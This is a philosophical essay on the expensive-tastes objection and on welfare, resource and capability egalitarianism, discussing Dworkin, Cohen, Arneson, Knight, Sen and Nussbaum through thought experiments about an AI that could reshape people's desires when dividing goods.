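Dworkin made an exception for cravings that a person wishes she did not have because they interfere with what she wants to do with her life. His example in *Sovereign Virtue* is someone who finds tap water unbearable compared with bottled water, admits she has no good reason for this, and would like to be rid of the craving. Because it is more like a physical handicap than an ambition, she can in principle ask for compensation. Cohen objected that some people are too unreflective to wish their cravings away, and that it seems unfair to help them less for that reason. He also pointed out that a lover of rarely performed music may regret that his taste is expensive without regretting the taste itself.

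This exception means a resource egalitarian need not oppose every deliberate change of desire. If a cheap and safe treatment would let the woman enjoy tap water, offering it to her would be a sensible way of giving her what she is owed. Felix's case is different because he is glad that he loves Burgundy.

### A contented person's share

Under equality of resources, Ana and Ben each get half of their 100 units, however much either needs to be satisfied. If the AI uses 10 units to make Ben easier to please, 90 are left to divide and each gets 45. Under equality of welfare, that treatment raised Ana's share from 20 units to 45. Here it lowers her share from 50 to 45, so she has no reason to want it.

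The same is true of the village where 100 people share 200 units and Ben needs 101 times as much as anyone else. Each villager gets 2 units whatever Ben wants, so his 99 neighbours have nothing to gain from changing him. If Ana takes evening classes and comes home wanting to travel, her share and everyone else's stay the same.

Treating both Ana and Ben until they need almost nothing would not free any money either. After spending 20 units on treatment, the AI would have 80 left and would owe each of them 40. If it gave them 2 units each and put the other 76 towards a cathedral, it would be taking 38 from each, even though both would be happy with 2. The main reason for a resource egalitarian to think that the AI gains nothing by reshaping desires is that a person's fair share does not shrink when she becomes content with less.

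The argument concerns only the incentive that comes from equality. An AI also told to raise welfare would still have a reason to change Ben's tastes, and changing what people want could also move the prices in an auction. But the AI could no longer justify changing Ben's tastes on the grounds that they left Ana with less than her share.

### Whether the wine lover is worse off

Clayton, developing Dworkin's reply to Cohen, argues that people like Felix are usually no worse off than people like Nora. This differs from the position discussed so far, on which Felix is worse off but equality does not entitle him to help. Clayton relies on what he calls the first-person test, also known as the continuity test. On this test, a person can claim to be worse off than somebody else only if she would also think so when considering how her own life is going.

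Cohen described Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul could afford to fish, but he hates it and cannot help hating it. Cohen thought equality required a subsidy for Paul. Clayton asks whether Paul would rather have Fred's tastes. If he would not, because he values photography and the pleasure it gives him, then he doesn't regard Fred as better off and cannot in good faith ask for compensation on that ground. Dworkin thought it bizarre for a man to want compensation for the bad luck of having decided that Mozart is more intriguing than hip-hop.

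Clayton supports the test with the example of two men, David and Michael, who live in the same circumstances and both want only to play football. Michael then acquires a taste for cricket, which costs more, and his welfare falls. But he is delighted, and thinks his life is now more successful than David's. Equality of welfare would require David to help pay for what Michael considers good luck, and that requirement is very hard to defend.

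The test does not exclude everyone. Dworkin wrote of "buzz addicts", who care about feeling good and do not mind where the feeling comes from. A buzz addict with expensive tastes might well envy somebody who gets the same buzz from beer, and Clayton accepts that she can complain. She would presumably also be happy to have her tastes changed. Most people, however, want to enjoy particular things.

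A critic could reply that Paul may be worse off in one respect without being worse off overall. He would not exchange lives with Fred, but he cares about enjoying himself and has less enjoyment than Fred. Clayton answers that some people with expensive tastes give no weight to welfare, but Paul does. Clayton also argues that welfare comparisons are irrelevant to justice, but the critic denies exactly that. So Paul may have some complaint, but it would not justify changing him. He misses the enjoyment of taking photographs, and an AI that taught him to love fishing would not give him that.

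The test gives Felix a stronger argument against treatment than the rule that he must live within his share. If he would not exchange his tastes for Nora's, he has no disadvantage for the AI to cure. The test offers less protection to people who have already lowered their expectations to fit a small share, because they may sincerely deny that anyone is better off. Giving them an equal number of clamshells would protect them better than asking whom they envy.

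Clayton adds that the test should appeal to liberals because it lets people judge their position by their own convictions rather than by an official list of goods. In practice, though, officials would need to know what people would prefer or would have insured against, and citizens would find it hard to check the answers. Rawls's lists of liberties and incomes are cruder but much easier to use in public.

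### Expensive tastes in other currencies

Some philosophers reply that expensive tastes are not a special problem for equality of welfare, because similar cases arise whatever we try to equalize. Imagine a woman who races motorcycles, knowing the risks, and wrecks her knees. If we count health as a resource and try to keep everyone's resources equal, we have to pay for new knees, and pay again if she wrecks them in another race. Or suppose a man moves to a remote island for the view and then needs a helicopter to take part in public life. If we try to keep people's capabilities equal, we have to pay for the helicopter.

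Resource and capability theorists can avoid these results. Dworkin would say that the racer took a risk she could have insured against. A capability theorist could say that the man had the freedom to take part in public life before he moved. But these are rules about responsibility, and someone who favours equal welfare can adopt similar ones. *Pluralist welfare egalitarianism and the expensive tastes objection* instead combines equality of welfare with other values. It considers two proposals that give weight to efficiency as well as equality. Both separate the expensive tastes that deserve compensation from those that do not, but the article rejects them because they have other unattractive results and suggests a constraint of fairness in their place.

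The reply works for Louis. Whatever a theory equalizes, people can make themselves need more resources to stay equal, and every theory needs a way to treat those who do so on purpose. The reply works much less well for Jude, who never needed more than others. Holding people responsible for their choices gives a welfare egalitarian a reason to refuse him the trip to Spain, but no reason to raise the small share he had while he was easy to please.

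Under resource theories, too, some people receive less because they need less. Someone with good eyesight, for example, gets no compensation for blindness. But to reduce a blind woman's claim to resources, an AI would have to restore her sight or give her something else that people would accept in its place, whereas under equality of welfare it would only have to make her happier.

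## The case for equal opportunity for welfare

A welfare egalitarian can refuse to pay for Louis's claret and still hold that welfare is what matters for equality. Louis set out to acquire his taste, but many people with expensive tastes did not. A man who grew up on fine food until his parents lost their money may be just as miserable eating beans, though he chose neither his upbringing nor the taste it gave him. The natural proposal is to compensate people only for shortfalls in welfare that they did not choose.

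Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, thought Dworkin had overlooked this view by confusing the question of whether to equalize welfare or resources with the question of whether to equalize outcomes or opportunities. Dworkin had compared a version of equal opportunity for resources with plain equality of welfare, so his objections to equality of welfare did not show that resources were better to equalize.

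Arneson agreed that plain equality of welfare was a poor ideal. Like Dworkin, he thought that a gambler who loses has no claim on the winner. Someone who devotes herself to saving whales may end up with less of what she wants for herself than a similar person who looks after his own interests, but in his view nobody owes her the difference. Arneson didn't fault any of these people, but he thought they should bear the foreseeable results of their choices.

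Arneson found Rawls's claim that people are responsible for their tastes too vague. If it means that a person's tastes came entirely from things she controlled, it is false of everybody. If it means that she could now change them with some difficulty, it may well be true, but then the difficulty matters. Arneson concluded that others should compensate her at least enough that she could become as satisfied as they are by adapting her tastes now.

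Suppose other people need 20 units of resources to reach a certain level of welfare and Ben needs 80. If a year of patient effort would reduce his need to 60, Arneson's rule entitles him to at least 60, and he can choose whether to make the effort. If a machine could reduce his need to 20 within days, the rule guarantees him only 20. Arneson was not thinking of machines, but the least Ben can claim under his rule already depends on how easily Ben could change.

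### Equal decision trees

Arneson defined equal opportunity for welfare by imagining a decision tree for each person, starting at the beginning of adult life. Each path through the tree is a possible life, and its value is the preference satisfaction the person could expect from it. Two people have equal opportunity when their best paths are worth the same, their second-best paths are worth the same, and so on down the list. Suppose Ana could become a nurse, keep a shop or drift from job to job, with an expected lifetime welfare of 60, 50 or 20. Ben's options may be quite different, but they must also be worth 60, 50 and 20. If Ben then chooses his worst option and Ana chooses her best, he has no complaint about being worse off than she is.

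Equal decision trees are little use to someone who cannot see the options or lacks the willpower to carry out a choice. So Arneson also required people to be equally able to use their options, or to have better options that make up for being less able, unless the difference is their own fault. In a 1995 postscript he mentioned guardrails at cliff edges, which mostly help the inattentive, and compulsory saving for old age, which mostly helps the short-sighted. He also corrected his earlier claim that any remaining inequality would be within people's control, since lightning can strike one of two equally prudent people and miss the other. He described a stricter version that requires equally prudent people to end up equally well off, and found it hard to say which version was better.

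Arneson counted the self-interested preferences a person would have if she thought about them calmly, clearly and with full information, rather than whatever she happens to want. He distinguished two kinds. Her first-best preferences are those she would arrive at if she could correct her actual preferences without effort or expense. Her second-best preferences also take into account how stubbornly she would resist correction, what it would take to overcome her resistance, and how likely anybody is to try. A man with a fixed love of cheap thrills might have a first-best preference for poetry. But for a birthday present that does him good, Arneson recommends a bottle of jug wine, because a volume of Shelley would be wasted on him as he is. Arneson's decision trees use second-best preferences.

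Easy preference engineering would bring the two closer together. If an AI could teach the man to love Shelley in an afternoon, his resistance would no longer be a reason to buy him the wine. The change might be an improvement for him, since it would give him a preference he would have had on reflection. Felix's case is less clear, because his love of Burgundy might survive any amount of calm reflection, or a well-informed Felix might count its price against it. Arneson noted that, because preferences can change along the way, the most prudent path is not simply the one with the most satisfaction over a lifetime, and that prudence depends partly on what a person actually prefers. He did not say how, so it remains open whether a life in which Felix learns to love plain food is the best path on Felix's tree.

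### A man whose arms hurt

Cohen agreed that choice should matter but thought welfare was only part of what people should have equal access to. His example was a man with two misfortunes. The man's legs are paralysed, so he should get a wheelchair however happy he is, just as Tiny Tim should. His arms work unusually well, but moving them causes severe pain afterwards, which only an expensive medicine can prevent. Cohen was sure that egalitarians would pay for the medicine too.

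Help with the man's legs compensates for an inability, but help with his arms cannot, because he moves them better than most people do. Cohen distinguished between what is difficult for a person and what is costly. He would have found it extremely difficult to carry someone to Heathrow on the back of his bicycle, but not costly, since he loved that kind of challenge and had nothing else to do. Writing a cheque for £500 would have been costly but not at all difficult. Moving his arms is likewise very costly for the man in the example, though he finds it easy.

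A resource egalitarian might answer that the man lacks a resource, the ability to avoid pain. Cohen replied that this is concern for welfare expressed in the language of resources. A better answer might be that people would insure against such a condition, which is roughly what Dworkin suggested when Cohen asked him about people who are gloomy by nature. Insurance would pay for the man's medicine, but people would buy it because pain is bad to feel, so welfare still has a place in the scheme. The example seriously weakens the view that only resources matter, though it doesn't show that every unsatisfied taste deserves the same treatment as pain.

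Cohen called his own view equal access to advantage. He preferred "access" to "opportunity" because a weak person may have the same opportunities as a strong one and still be unable to use them. He admitted that he had no systematic way to say what counts as an advantage, or to weigh bad legs against painful arms.

Cohen decided whether someone with a disadvantage should receive help by asking whether she could have avoided it and whether she could overcome it now. If she could have avoided it, she has no claim. If she could not have avoided it but could overcome it now, others should subsidize her effort to overcome it, and they need to compensate her for living with it only if that would be cheaper. She is owed compensation without that condition only if she could not have avoided the disadvantage and cannot overcome it now. This was why Cohen wanted to subsidize Paul's photography.

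### Tastes that rest on a judgment

Cohen revised this position in a 2004 essay, *Expensive Taste Rides Again*. *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009) describes the changes in detail. In one of them, Cohen clarified that what matters is whether a person is responsible for the fact that her taste is expensive, rather than for the taste itself.

Knight illustrates the difference with Steve and Harry, who have £10 each. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from a £2 hamburger, so his money buys him 50. Steve gets 10 units from a £10 steak and only 1 from a hamburger, so his money buys him at most 10. Steve cultivated his taste deliberately, but he did so when a steak also cost £2 and nobody could have expected the price to rise. On Cohen's clarified view, Steve has a claim because, although he chose to like steak, he did not choose to get so little welfare from his money.

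The larger change concerned people who knew all along that their tastes would be expensive. Cohen now distinguished judgmental tastes, which involve a judgment that their object is valuable, from brute tastes, which do not. Somebody who loves Berg's music because she thinks it is great has a judgmental taste, while Cohen gave his own liking for Diet Coke as an example of a brute one. He no longer held that a person must pay for an expensive judgmental taste just because she chose to develop it or could now train herself out of it. He argued that she could not reasonably have passed it up, given what she believed, and that asking her to drop it now means asking her to accept "an alienation from what is deep in" her.

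Cohen now took a person's approval of her own taste as a reason to compensate her, whereas Dworkin had taken it as a reason to refuse. Both views have some merit. It would be odd for Felix to call his love of opera a misfortune, but he can be glad of it and still be sorry that tickets cost so much. Arneson made a similar point with two tribes that use different cactus products in their religious ceremonies. If the price of one product rises sharply, the tribe that needs it can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its religion.

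The revision makes Louis a difficult case. He wants claret and plovers' eggs because he believes they will make his life better, so his taste appears to be judgmental. Cohen would still not compensate people who develop expensive tastes out of snobbery, or who gamble that they will be able to afford them. Knight finds this puzzling, since those tastes also rest on judgments.

### The charge of collapse

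In reply to Cohen's original view, Dworkin argued that equal opportunity for welfare "turns out to be equality of welfare under a different name". As Knight reports the argument, people cultivate tastes because they have other, more basic tastes that they did not cultivate. Louis trained himself to love claret because he already wanted a refined life, and he never chose to want that. If we trace any taste back far enough, we reach something unchosen. On this argument, nobody is responsible for an expensive taste, so everyone who has one, including Louis, should receive compensation, and the view becomes plain equality of welfare. Holtug (2015), in *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes*, presents Dworkin's reply as a dilemma. Either the view collapses in this way, or it relies on an account of luck that Dworkin considers incoherent or at least inadequate.

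Arneson had conceded part of this in 1989. If hard determinism is true, and we are not responsible for our choices because they have prior causes, then equal opportunity for welfare and equality of welfare are equivalent. Cohen accepted that his theory might be deeply entangled in the problem of free will and called that "just tough luck". He added that choices can be more or less genuine. For example, the more a person knew about what she was getting into, the less she can complain. This is a fair answer to the demand for a sharp line between choice and luck. It does not answer someone who thinks that no choice is genuine at all, but that person will object to the idea of responsibility wherever it appears, including in Dworkin's treatment of gamblers.

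Knight argues that the 2004 version comes close to collapse for a different reason, even if people do choose some of their tastes. Cohen would refuse only someone who chose a taste without any judgment of value behind it, and such a person is hard to find. Suppose Jerry tries Diet Coke out of curiosity and finds he cannot do without it. He did not judge the drink to be valuable, but he thought it worth finding out what it tasted like, so he could have refused it only by going against his own judgment. The same is true if Jerry makes his choices by rolling dice and a roll leads him to Diet Coke, because he judged that this was a good way to live. If he drank it on pure impulse, no judgment was involved, but it seems harsh to penalize him for being impulsive when he would not be penalized in the other two cases.

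Knight proposes that we stop treating value judgments as a separate ground for compensation. Such judgments might reduce people's responsibility for their tastes to different degrees, since one person would be in anguish if she gave up the theatre and another would hardly notice. Knight doesn't claim that justice requires compensation in these cases. His proposal fits the variety of real tastes better than a division into brute and judgmental ones, but the hard part of the question can't be answered without a theory of responsibility, which nobody has yet supplied.

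### When the change is cheap

Knight found one other group whom Cohen could refuse. These are people with a costlessly removable expensive taste, which its owner does not identify with and could lose without spending money or time or suffering any other inconvenience. Knight considered such tastes little more than a possibility, so they left "barely a sliver" between Cohen's view and equality of welfare. A safe and nearly free treatment from an AI would make them common. It would also weaken Dworkin's argument from the origin of tastes, because someone who had no choice about acquiring a taste would now have a choice about keeping it. (Dworkin could reply that people don't choose the wants that lead them to refuse treatment either.)

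This way of saving the theory would be hard on Ben. Suppose he never chose to be hard to please and now receives 80 of the 100 units, which gives him and Ana a welfare of 20 each. The AI then offers him the 10-unit treatment that would make him as easy to satisfy as she is. Ben can now overcome his disadvantage for much less than it costs to compensate him, so under Cohen's 1989 test he can claim the treatment but not his extra income. If he accepts, each has 45 units and a welfare of 45. If he refuses, and the AI still gives him 45 units in money, his welfare falls to 11.25.

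Ben's mind has not been altered, but because he refused the AI's offer, his welfare is now little more than half what it was before he was asked. The offer alone lets the AI stop providing resources for his tastes without changing him. Requiring the AI to obtain people's consent would not help Ben much, since he can withhold it only by giving up 35 units.

Arneson's decision trees give Ben a partial defence. Arneson thought we should count how people feel about facing a set of options, as well as what the options would bring them. If Ben hates having to choose between his income and his tastes, that lowers the value of his tree. Ana can have a welfare of 45 without letting anyone alter her, but Ben can have it only if he submits to treatment, so their best paths are really equal only if he doesn't mind being treated. Arneson's 1989 definition also requires their second-best paths to be equal,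 but the AI could meet that requirement without helping Ben, by giving Ana an equally bad option that she would never take.

Cohen considered a man who has innocently acquired an expensive taste in music and is offered free therapy, with no unpleasantness, to rid him of it. Cohen thought equality entitles the man to the therapy if he agrees to it, even if he is sorry to lose the taste. He also thought it might be right to provide a concert hall for people who refuse the therapy because of their musical convictions. That does not fit easily with his rule about disadvantages a person could now overcome. In 2004 he distinguished people who can refuse treatment because of what they value from people who cannot, which gives a reason for the exception.

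Greta is one of Cohen's people who feel the cold badly, and she receives a subsidy for extra fuel. The AI offers her a pill that would make ordinary rooms comfortable for her. She sees nothing admirable in shivering, and the fuel was only a way to make her comfortable. The pill does the same at less cost, much like the medicine for the man with painful arms. If Greta refuses it for no particular reason, she should lose the subsidy, provided the pill really protects her. If it only stopped her noticing the cold while her health suffered, she would still need the fuel and should keep the subsidy. She is also entitled to good evidence that the pill is safe, preferably from someone other than the AI, because the AI would save money if she took it.

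Tom dislikes beans, cheap bread and most of what his neighbours eat. He grew up on expensive food and enjoys it more, but he doesn't think it is better in any important way. The AI offers to make him enjoy beans as much as he now enjoys steak. He would lose nothing he values and would get the pleasure his extra income was supposed to buy. So he too should usually have to choose between accepting the change and paying for his own steak. If he refuses because he can't be bothered, his claim to extra income is no stronger than that of Cohen's man who shops at Fortnum's.

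But Tom might refuse because he does not want an AI rearranging his mind. Knight points out that this refusal presumably rests on a value judgment too, and asks how Cohen could respect such judgments when people acquire tastes but ignore them when people keep them. Cohen does need an answer, and the best one may be that Tom's objection is to the treatment and has nothing to do with food. His neighbours can enjoy their dinner without letting an AI alter their minds, and equality should not impose that condition on him alone. He should keep his claim if the AI can only offer to alter his brain, but if it can offer a cookery course or a better way to season beans, he should take it or pay for his own steak.

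Miriam spends her life recording a language whose last eleven speakers are elderly and live far away. She needs money for travel and equipment, and without it she is unhappy. The AI offers to make her equally fond of the birds in her local park. She refuses because she believes the language is worth saving, and enjoying birds would not save it. The treatment would cure her frustration by removing her reason for it. She should not lose compensation for turning it down.

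It is a separate question whether Miriam had a claim to begin with. Dworkin would tell her to pay for the project out of her fair share. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, whose objections Cohen discussed at length, argued that a person's willingness to go hungry to build a monument to his god does not give him as strong a claim to help with the monument as he has to help with food. Cohen was more generous about expensive religious projects, but he would not compensate a believer for the guilt his religion requires him to feel, or pay for a monument that had to be expensive in order to count as worship. In those cases the burden is part of the commitment, and the believer would not choose to be without it. This limit does not exclude Miriam, who would happily do without the air fares. But if her neighbours owed her nothing towards the fares before the AI made its offer, her refusal does not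 oblige them to help.

The difference between Tom and Miriam gives the AI a new reason to interfere. If it is paying for Miriam's travel, it could save money by weakening her belief that the language matters and then offering her the birds. As Knight reads Cohen, a person's past convictions can excuse her for having acquired a taste, but only her present ones make it unreasonable to expect her to give it up. Once she stopped caring about the language, Miriam would be in Tom's position and would have to accept the birds or lose her money. To protect her, a welfare egalitarian would have to judge her refusal by the convictions she held before the AI interfered.

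## The case for equal capabilities

Judging Miriam's refusal by her earlier convictions protects her because she once had ambitious ones, but some people never did. A girl who grows up expecting to leave school at ten may never have wanted to stay longer, so she has no earlier ambition to judge by. Capability egalitarians build much of their case on people like her. They think we should compare what people are able to do and be, because what people want depends heavily on what they have learned to expect.

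### How the fox stops wanting grapes

Elster's fox doesn't choose to stop wanting the grapes, and he isn't aware that he has changed. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes the other kinds of change that Elster distinguished from this one. When people learn from experience, their new preferences usually last, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when circumstances do, as when someone prefers the city while she lives there and the country once she has moved. A wishful thinker changes her view of her situation but keeps the desire. A person who shapes her own character decides that she would do better to want something else, and works at wanting it.

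Someone who plans her character may end up like the fox, wanting only what she can get. Elster objected to how the fox came to have such desires. In an epigraph to Elster's chapter, Serge-Christophe Kolm remarks that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had not deceived himself about the grapes. A Buddhist would see the grapes as they are and let go of wanting them.

Elster put desires that someone else deliberately induces in yet another class. So if the AI drugs Felix without asking, his new love of plain food is not, strictly, an adaptive preference. If he asks for the treatment because he is tired of caring about wine, he is closer to the person who plans her character. But Elster objected to judging a division of goods by wants that a lack of options has shaped, and his objection applies at least as well when whoever divides the goods has shaped the wants on purpose.

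Elster also proposed a practical test. If a person wants to do something, and is free to do it and free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. But an AI could treat Felix and then leave a bottle of Burgundy on his table. He would be free to drink it and would ignore it, so his new preference would pass. The test therefore doesn't protect people against the AI, though this doesn't refute Elster, who claimed only that it excludes adaptive preferences.

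Nussbaum thought Elster was too suspicious of adaptation. Children who want to fly like birds eventually drop the idea and are probably better off for it. She herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. People give up such wishes because they notice their circumstances, much as the fox did, and nobody thinks we should revive them. Elster's own examples included people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. For Nussbaum, the difference is that they had a right to equality, while nobody has a right to be an opera star. If she is correct, we need to know what people are owed, as well as how a want arose, to tell whether anything is wrong with it.

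### Small mercies

Many of the people Sen wrote about had been poor for so long that they had no earlier desire to give up. LibreTexts quotes his remark that someone who is underfed, unsheltered and ill can still score high on happiness or desire fulfilment if he has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen thought that what people think is feasible affects what they dare to desire and what it pains them to go without.

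In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) considers a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen accepts that the man's happiness is worth something, but denies that happiness is the only thing that counts. If it were, we would have to say that the man is doing well despite his deprivation.

Sen extended this argument to welfare defined as desire fulfilment by distinguishing desiring something from valuing it. A person can still value something she lacks and has learned to be happy without. "Because I desire it" would be a poor explanation of why she values it, though valuing something is an excellent reason to desire it. Sen also pointed out that people limit their desires to keep their aspirations realistic. A sick man may therefore stop longing for health without valuing it any less, and an AI that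 measures his longing will conclude that he needs very little.

Nussbaum reports a survey that Sen used as evidence. A year after the Bengal famine of 1943, researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health questioned people near Calcutta, including many widows and widowers. Of the widowers, 45.6% called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows gave either answer, and none chose "indifferent". Yet widows in India tend to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. If an AI assigned doctors according to these answers, widowers would get about eighteen times as many as an equal number of widows.

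We can't tell from the survey whether the widows felt well or had merely learned not to complain to officials. Only feeling well would be adaptation in Sen's sense. If the widows were holding back complaints, a patient AI that gained their trust might learn how they felt. But if they really did feel well, better questions about how they felt would not have revealed any illness, and somebody would have had to examine them.

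### Women who did not feel wronged

Nussbaum based her own argument partly on women she met in India. One of them, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest, because she thought this was simply how things were. Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She hated the violence but regarded it as part of a woman's lot, and it had not occurred to her that he was violating her rights.

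In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme raised their awareness, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much more discontented. They demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they washed more often and kept flies off their food.

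If we measure welfare by satisfaction, the programme at first made these women worse off, just as Ana's evening classes did when they made her want to travel. A welfare-equalizing AI would have had a reason to cancel it. The women later told Nussbaum that they were happy with the improvements, and she reports that they would not have chosen to go back, so a welfare egalitarian who took a longer view could also have supported the programme. But that defence works only if there was no easier way to make them happy. The women were already fairly contented, and an AI skilled in persuasion could have kept them so without laying any pipes.

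Nussbaum also discusses the Self-Employed Women's Association, whose members watched videos of women like themselves doing health work and gained the confidence to try new things. She points out that videos can just as well teach women to stay hidden at home, or to believe they were made for abuse. We call the first kind of change progress because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good. The method of persuasion may be the same in both cases, so we have to look at what it leads people to want and what they can do afterwards.

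### What a person is able to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* lists being able to be well nourished, to get married and to travel as examples of capabilities. A functioning is actually doing or being one of these things. Sen often illustrated the difference with fasting. A man who fasts and a man who starves in a famine may eat equally little, but only the man who fasts could choose to eat.

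Whether money or goods give someone a capability depends on what capability theorists call conversion factors, which may be personal, social and political, or environmental. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* mentions that pregnant women have special nutritional needs, so an equal ration of food may not keep them as healthy as other people.

Suppose Ida and Marek each have an income of 300 a week. Ida can walk and Marek uses a wheelchair. He pays extra for a ground-floor flat and for maintaining the chair. The buses in their town have steps, so he has to take taxis, which cost him 20 for each day he goes out, while Ida's bus pass costs 20 a week.

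| | Ida | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly income | 300 | 300 |
| Rent, food and equipment | 180 | 220 |
| Left for travel and everything else | 120 | 80 |
| Cost of going out on five days | 20 | 100 |
| Left after going out on five days | 100 | not affordable |

Ida can afford everything Marek can and still have money left over. Sen called the simplest way of ranking lives a dominance ordering, in which one life ranks above another if it has more of at least one valuable thing and no less of any other. On the figures in the table, Ida's position dominates Marek's, and we can establish this without asking how either of them feels.

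We can also set a threshold. If a decent life in this town requires being able to go out five days a week and having 40 left for everything else, Marek needs 140 after rent, food and equipment. He has 80, so he is 60 short. The town could give him the money or put ramps on the buses. With ramps, he could use the same pass as Ida and would have 60 left, which takes him over the threshold. Ida would still have 100 left, so someone who wanted them to have equal capability, and not merely enough, would also move 20 from her income to his. Each would then have 80 left after travelling.

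Comparisons get harder when neither person dominates the other. Suppose Ida, who cannot read, scores 9 out of ten for mobility and 2 for education, while Marek scores 3 and 9. If we add up the scores, Marek is ahead by 12 to 11, but if we count mobility twice, Ida is ahead by 20 to 15. Sen acknowledged that dominance reasoning leaves cases like this unranked until somebody decides how important each item is. If we set a threshold of 5 for each item, we don't need a total, because Ida has a claim to help with reading and Marek has a claim to help with mobility.

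Cohen agreed with Sen that we should look at how well nourished a person is, not only at her food supply or her satisfaction with her meals. He thought Sen had discovered something important, but that "capability" was too narrow a name for it, because goods do more for people than enable them to do things. Clean water, for example, protects a baby from cholera without the baby doing anything. The narrowness of the term is a problem for anyone who has to specify exactly what to equalize. It matters less to the argument about contentment, because a person does not become better nourished, or more able to take a bus, just because she stops minding.

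### Ten things to secure

Sen never committed to a definite list of the most important capabilities, but Nussbaum proposed one with ten headings: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She wanted every citizen to reach a threshold in each, and did not think more of one could make up for too little of another. To have a capability, a person needs both the inner ability and the actual option, so teaching a woman to run a business does not give her the capability if the law forbids her to own one.

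Nussbaum uses her list of capabilities to check which preferences should count when society chooses its basic principles. If a woman has grown used to having no vote and would rather not have one, her preference doesn't count, but it does if she is equally used to having a vote and wants to keep it. This rule can be fair only if we already have good reasons to think that the vote matters.

Nussbaum includes an item on her list mainly because she thinks a life worthy of human dignity requires it, and she tests that idea against people's considered judgments. People's desires play a smaller part. She used to treat property rights as merely useful, partly because American libertarians appealed to them so often when opposing redistribution. Women in India convinced her that being able to own land in their own names was far more important than she had thought, so she gave property a more prominent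 place. She included the item about other species because Scandinavian participants in the project insisted on it. Some South Asian participants never thought it very important, and Nussbaum regarded the question as unresolved.

She was also encouraged that people who have gained these capabilities rarely want to give them up. Women who learn to read are glad of it, and those who learn to stand up to domestic violence do not go back to accepting it. She anticipated the objection that desires are easy to shape, so any government could justify itself by pointing to desires it had produced. She answered that culture can blunt people's desires for food, health, security and the use of their reason but cannot remove them entirely. She accepted that the objection would be powerful if desires were adaptive "through and through".

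A welfare-equalizing AI that could reshape any desire would put people in that position. It could make them reluctant to give up whatever it had given them, so their reluctance would no longer be evidence of anything. Nussbaum would still have her argument from dignity, but she would lose the independent support she hoped to get from people's wishes. Anyone who doubts the argument from dignity would have much less reason to accept her list.

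### Content but confined

Cohen used the example of Tiny Tim, who needs a wheelchair, to argue against both equality of welfare and equality of opportunity for welfare. Tim's sunny disposition means he needs little to stay happy, so he already has plenty of opportunity for welfare and would not get a wheelchair under either view. Cohen held that Tim's happiness alone does not cancel his claim to one, though he accepted that the needs of people who could walk but were desperately miserable might be more urgent if their misery could be cured.

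A welfare egalitarian can explain why we give out wheelchairs without asking about happiness by saying that disability usually makes people less happy and that checking each case would cost too much, so a general rule is good enough. Cohen found this unpersuasive even in 1989. An AI that knew everyone in its care well could check each case at almost no cost, so it would have no reason to follow the general rule. If it found that Tim was happy, it would spend the money on somebody else. Anyone who thinks that would be a mistake must believe the wheelchair had some purpose besides making Tim happy.

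Suppose that Viktor, who is 81 and unsteady on his feet, lives on the fifth floor of a building whose lift has broken. He misses the café and his friends at the chess club. The repair would cost 40,000. Instead of paying for it, the AI that manages the building talks to him every evening for a few weeks, until he no longer cares for chess or company and is happiest in his armchair. He is now as satisfied as his neighbours on the ground floor.

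By the standard of equal welfare, the AI has solved the problem. A capability egalitarian would say that it has not begun to solve it, because Viktor still cannot leave the building, even though the AI has made him content to stay inside. A neighbour in a similar building with a working lift might also spend every day in an armchair and be just as content, but he can go out when his daughter gets married or when he gets bored.

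Nussbaum wrote that even if we could engineer things so that people reliably adapted to a very low standard of living, "this would not be the end of the issue". She held that it matters in itself when a person cannot get enough to eat or cannot move about, whether or not that person minds. She also thought such engineering was not purely imaginary. John Stuart Mill had argued in the nineteenth century that men wanted women to be willing as well as obedient, and that men had used the whole force of education to make them so.

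A capability egalitarian can accept that the AI has done Viktor some good by making him happier in his flat. If nobody could ever repair the lift, helping him to enjoy staying in might be kind. Some philosophers go further and argue that a person who has adapted is as well off as she feels. But the capability egalitarian holds that the owner still has to repair the lift, even if Viktor is content without it.

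### Who decides what people need?

If what people want does not settle what they should have, somebody else apparently has to decide. Classical liberals object that Sen's view is therefore paternalistic, meaning that it overrules people for their own good. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Amartya Sen as paternalist* praises him for recognizing how much markets matter but calls his commitment to the values of a free society equivocal. It finds a dangerous tendency towards paternalism especially in his discussion of adaptive preferences, because he questions whether people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value. Feminists who criticize women's preferences face a similar complaint, that they have no standing to tell real women what is good for them.

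Sen can reply that his approach aims to give people freedom, which they can use or not as they please. He also declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities for every society, preferring to leave the choice to public discussion. And he distinguished desiring something from valuing it, so helping people may be consistent with their own judgment. The sick man who no longer longs for health may still value it, and if he does, treating him doesn't impose a foreign idea of the good life. Nussbaum doubted that Sen managed without a list. Sen worried about the widows' health and never about the short man who gives up his dream of playing basketball, so he must have had some idea of which things matter most.

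In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argued that anyone who defends universal norms must distinguish among people's desires. She answered the charge of paternalism mainly by separating what governments should provide from what citizens should do. A government should ensure that a woman can vote, work and leave the house unveiled, but she is free to do none of these things. Nussbaum described Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but vehemently refused when a political lobby asked her to help make veiling compulsory.

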